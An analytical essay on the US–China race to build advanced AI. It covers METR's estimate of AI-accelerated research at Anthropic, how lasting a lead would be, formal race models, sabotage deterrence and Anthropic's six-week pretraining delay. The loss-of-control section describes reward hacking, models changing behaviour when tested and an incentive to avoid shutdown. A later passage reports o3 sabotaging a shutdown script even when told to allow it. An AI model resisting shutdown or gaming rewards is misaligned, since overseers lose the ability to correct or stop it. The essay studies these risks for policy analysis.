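AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. The best public evidence of how much this helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on the assessment. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

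The estimate is rough. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted details that might help competitors. The team saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

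Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger boost to researchers' work. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires finding better methods two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the work, so the work must increase four- to ninefold. Later discoveries are also harder, so Cotra guesses that the present boost is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold, though people can misjudge their own productivity.

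Such acceleration can widen a country's lead in capability even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose country A is seven months ahead of country B, and each advances one step a month. AI then doubles A's pace, and B's pace doubles seven months later, when it reaches the same stage. By then A has taken 14 more steps, so its lead has grown from 7 steps to 14. If each country's pace doubles again seven months after its first doubling, the lead grows to 28 steps, though B is still only seven months behind. The danger for B depends on whether A can do something lasting with its advantage during those seven months.

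B might not notice the acceleration in time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The internal models ruled that out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A foreign intelligence agency without METR's access could easily make the same mistake. But METR studied one American company, and its findings do not show that any Chinese company has accelerated in the same way.

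### Would the lead last?

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to be worth a race. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons through a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but competitors now knew that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on a competitor's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies did this by sending its models more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies could take still more, because a company's data centres are easier targets than a government's nuclear laboratories. A country that races ahead may therefore cause its rival to advance too, as in the reaction model, though here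 the rival copies instead of responding out of fear.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) similarly argues that a country that gave up safety rules for speed would gain an advantage lasting only months. Abiri cites test results in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.

Some technological leads do last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-printing machines, because manufacturing skill is hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI could produce another lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader until others catch up. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck is some evidence against that expectation, at least for the coming year. Competitors also cannot learn much from a model that a company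 uses only internally, unless they steal it.

Even a lasting lead in AI might not let one nuclear power disarm another. Some analysts fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or run a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replied in a 2025 essay that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. New ideas would also have to go through procurement and production. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

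If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country can lose only so much by underestimating its rival. The rival might gain wealth, influence and better cyberweapons, but it could not safely conquer a country that could still retaliate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident. They compare people who speculate about a superintelligence's weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison justifies a wide range of estimates, but it does not make the worst one likely. They also note that even an unfounded fear of losing its deterrent could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

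### Loss of control

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China. One side could lose the race, the race could start a war, or both sides could lose control of AI, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests.

Developers could lose control of an advanced AI system without anyone intending it. They train a system partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but capable systems often find other ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers may not learn which goal a system has until it faces a new situation. Leading models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. A system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards.

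In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence the same year, concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that such systems posed a large threat to humanity's survival or that they posed none.

According to Rendall and colleagues, racing makes loss of control more likely because powerful AI is faster and easier to build if one ignores safety. A race leaves less time for safety research and diverts money and staff from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. When many developers can each release a dangerous system, the outcome for everybody depends on the least cautious one.

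In the missile example, the government that bought too many missiles paid for them. If a government raced because it had overestimated its rival and then lost control of its own AI, the rival would suffer too. Each country therefore benefits if the other's systems are safe. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing AI safety research for a similar reason.

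Some writers doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says American-linked groups have built and promoted almost the entire story of such a race. If he is right, an American sprint to win the race could start it. But this view rests on what China says and does in public, which might look the same if China had a secret programme.

In their 2024 paper "The Manhattan Trap", Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A government races because it believes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If that is true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the government succeeds. A system able to defeat a great power might also escape its makers' control or help a few people seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments would prefer to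 hold back if each could trust the other to do the same.

The argument is weaker against someone who thinks superintelligence would be both decisive and easy to control. A government that believed this would still have to worry about a preventive attack, but not about losing control of its own system.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race. In June 2024 he wrote that a healthy American lead would leave "room to maneuver", so the United States could give up part of its lead to do extra safety work at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

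Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an agreement to slow down AI development would restrain only the United States, because they expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law. They also argue that compliance would be harder to verify than it is for missiles, which inspectors can count, because the same AI model can write a legal brief or plan a fraudulent email campaign. Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, according to a note at the end. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible and to deny China advanced chips and the tools for making them.

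Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down. But he rejects a complete stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He also thinks careful companies can compete to be safe, since good staff prefer to work for them and other companies then copy their practices.

The most persuasive case for racing combines these views. If someone will build superintelligence soon whatever the United States does, the most careful developer should speed up to get there first, because otherwise a more reckless rival would win and be more likely to cause a disaster.

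The safety argument for racing depends on the leader using its lead for safety work. A government that thinks its rival is one month behind will not pause for six months, so overestimating the rival removes this benefit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that important ideas would leak even from a project as secret as the Manhattan Project. If so, rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work.

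Rendall and colleagues also object to Aschenbrenner's assumptions that China would not attack first and that the American government would make safety a priority. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. Dodge and Hochberg report an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They treat this as a reason to stop such systems from spreading, but do not count it as a drawback of building them faster.

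### When it helps to know the rival's position

Mathematical models can show how a belief about a rival affects safety. In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, the chance of a disaster is 1 − *s*.

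Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. Let *e* measure their hostility. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a safe victory by the other team is as bad as a disaster. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. A victory at that level is worth *s* − *d* to it, while the leader's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore overtake the leader if

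*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader stays ahead by setting its safety level, *s*, to its lead, *d*, divided by the level of hostility, *e*, or by choosing full safety if *d*/*e* exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility (*e* = 1), the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the hostility lowers it to 40 percent.

Suppose the teams are completely hostile and the leader overestimates its rival, believing its own lead is 0.2 when it is really 0.6. The leader chooses safety of 0.2 instead of 0.6, which doubles the chance of a disaster from 40 to 80 percent. It wins, but it would also have won with the higher safety level. Now suppose the leader underestimates its rival, believing its lead is 0.6 when it is really 0.2. If the second team sees this, it can win with safety just below 0.4. The chance of a disaster is then about 60 percent,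 lower than the 80 percent that accurate knowledge would have produced, but the leader loses the race.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information tends to increase the danger. If two completely hostile teams know nothing about either team's capability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, each chooses safety of 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. If they know both capabilities, the average lead is one third and the average risk is 67 percent. But in a quarter of cases the lead is more than 0.5, and knowing it makes the race safer.

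Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later replaced the assumption that the faster team always wins with a model in which a lead only makes victory more likely. They found that a team can relax if it learns that its rival is far away in capability, but takes more risks if it learns that the rival is close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory nearly certain.

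In a third model, by Stafford and colleagues, safety research can sometimes backfire. According to Hatz's summary, investment in safety may encourage developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

In all these models, safety work slows a developer down. But some safety work also makes an AI system more useful, because customers want systems that follow instructions. To that extent, a developer can be careful without falling behind, and the danger is smaller than the models predict.

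### Race or wait?

A government has to compare the two costs before it knows how close its rival is. Suppose racing saves 100 units of harm if the rival is close to a decisive advantage, and nothing otherwise. Call the probability that the rival is close *p*. Racing also adds a chance *a* of a disaster that costs 1,000 units. The government should race only if

100*p* > 1,000*a*.

If *a* is 3 percent, racing has an expected loss of 30 units, so *p* must exceed 30 percent. If the rival speeds up in response and *a* rises to 6 percent, *p* must exceed 60 percent. If racing cost only 1 unit of money and added no danger, a 1 percent chance that the rival was close would be enough to justify it. The original insurance argument was about this purely financial kind of cost.

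| Assumption | Harm avoided if the rival is close | Added chance of disaster | Cost of disaster | Race if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 3% | 1,000 | 30% |
| The rival speeds up too | 100 | 6% | 1,000 | 60% |
| The rival speeds up, which halves the benefit of racing | 50 | 6% | 1,000 | Never |
| Racing adds little danger | 100 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5% |
| A victorious rival would dominate for generations | 500 | 3% | 1,000 | 6% |
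| The government also counts the rival's losses in a disaster | 100 | 3% | 2,000 | 60% |
| The disaster would be human extinction | 100 | 3% | 10,000 | Never |

These numbers are invented, and people disagree about every input. Those who expect AI to keep speeding up its own development think the harm avoided is large, while Arbel and Tokson would estimate it as small because they think leads soon disappear. How bad a disaster would be depends on whether it could be reversed and on how much weight a government gives to foreigners and future generations.

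The largest disagreement is about *a*. If victory by a careful country would prevent victory by a more reckless one, racing reduces the total danger and *a* is negative. The government should then race however unlikely the rival is to be close, provided racing has no other serious downside. If racing mainly makes both sides careless, *a* could be several percent. At *p* = 40 percent, a government that puts *a* at 3 percent should race and one that puts it at 6 percent should wait. More intelligence about the rival would resolve their disagreement only if it changed *p* a lot.

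Intelligence agencies also have to estimate the right *p*. A rival whose released models are only months behind is not necessarily close to a decisive advantage. A government can sometimes lower *p* without racing, by protecting its own models from theft or limiting the rival's access to chips. These measures add less danger than racing, though chip controls may prompt the rival to race.

Worst-case planning leads to conflicting policies on advanced AI, as it did when planners considered both Soviet strength and Soviet fear. Planners have reason to race if they assume the worst about the rival's progress, but reason to wait if they assume the worst about AI safety.

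### Sabotage and preventive attack

A government that fears its rival's AI could try to stop it instead of racing. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country could attack the other's most important AI infrastructure. Hatz explains that this shared vulnerability could deter either country from trying to dominate with superintelligence. The idea adapts mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other.

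A country that plans to sabotage a rival before it builds advanced AI needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how close the rival is. If it underestimates the rival, it will sabotage too late, and if it overestimates the rival, it may sabotage an ordinary research programme. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of working, prevents 100 units of harm if it works and the rival is close, and provokes retaliation that does 5 units of harm. Sabotage is then worth trying if *p*, the probability that the rival is close, exceeds 10 percent. But if there is also a 2 percent chance that sabotage leads to a war that does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from sabotage rises to 25 units and *p* must exceed 50 percent.

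Open war is harder to justify. In the Debs–Monteiro model, preventive attack is less attractive when war would be costly, and a war between nuclear powers could do more harm than almost anything it prevented. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival. They cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme.

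Rendall and his co-authors still do not rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw clear signs that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already a source of conflict. The more a government overestimates its rival's progress, the sooner it will think this is its last chance to act.

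### What a six-week delay costs

In November 2026 Anthropic provided a small test of what a developer loses by waiting. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Amodei's announcement that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, by at least six weeks, until January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

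Six weeks would be 12 to 23 percent of a lead of that size. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks much less of the lead would be lost. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

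The difference matters in the race-or-wait example. Suppose the extra safety work reduces the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 1 unit, and arriving first is worth 100 units. Suppose also that the rival will catch up within a year, with every day equally likely. A three-day delay would then have a 0.8 percent chance of changing the winner, an expected loss of 0.8 units, so the safety work would be worthwhile. If the delay were really six weeks, the expected loss would be 11.5 units, and the work would need to reduce the chance of disaster by more than 1.15 percentage points.

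Anthropic's delay may therefore have given security and safety staff six more weeks with little downside. Better security could even preserve its lead, since a thief who copied the model would catch up at once. But if the delay was meant to give society more time before dangerous AI arrived, two or three days achieved very little. That estimate comes from a forecasting model that nobody has been able to test against a real case, and the group behind the model wants a much longer pause.

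Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With the 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

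The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks Amodei expects domestic measures to achieve much more. Without an agreement, a country can delay safely only while its lead lasts.
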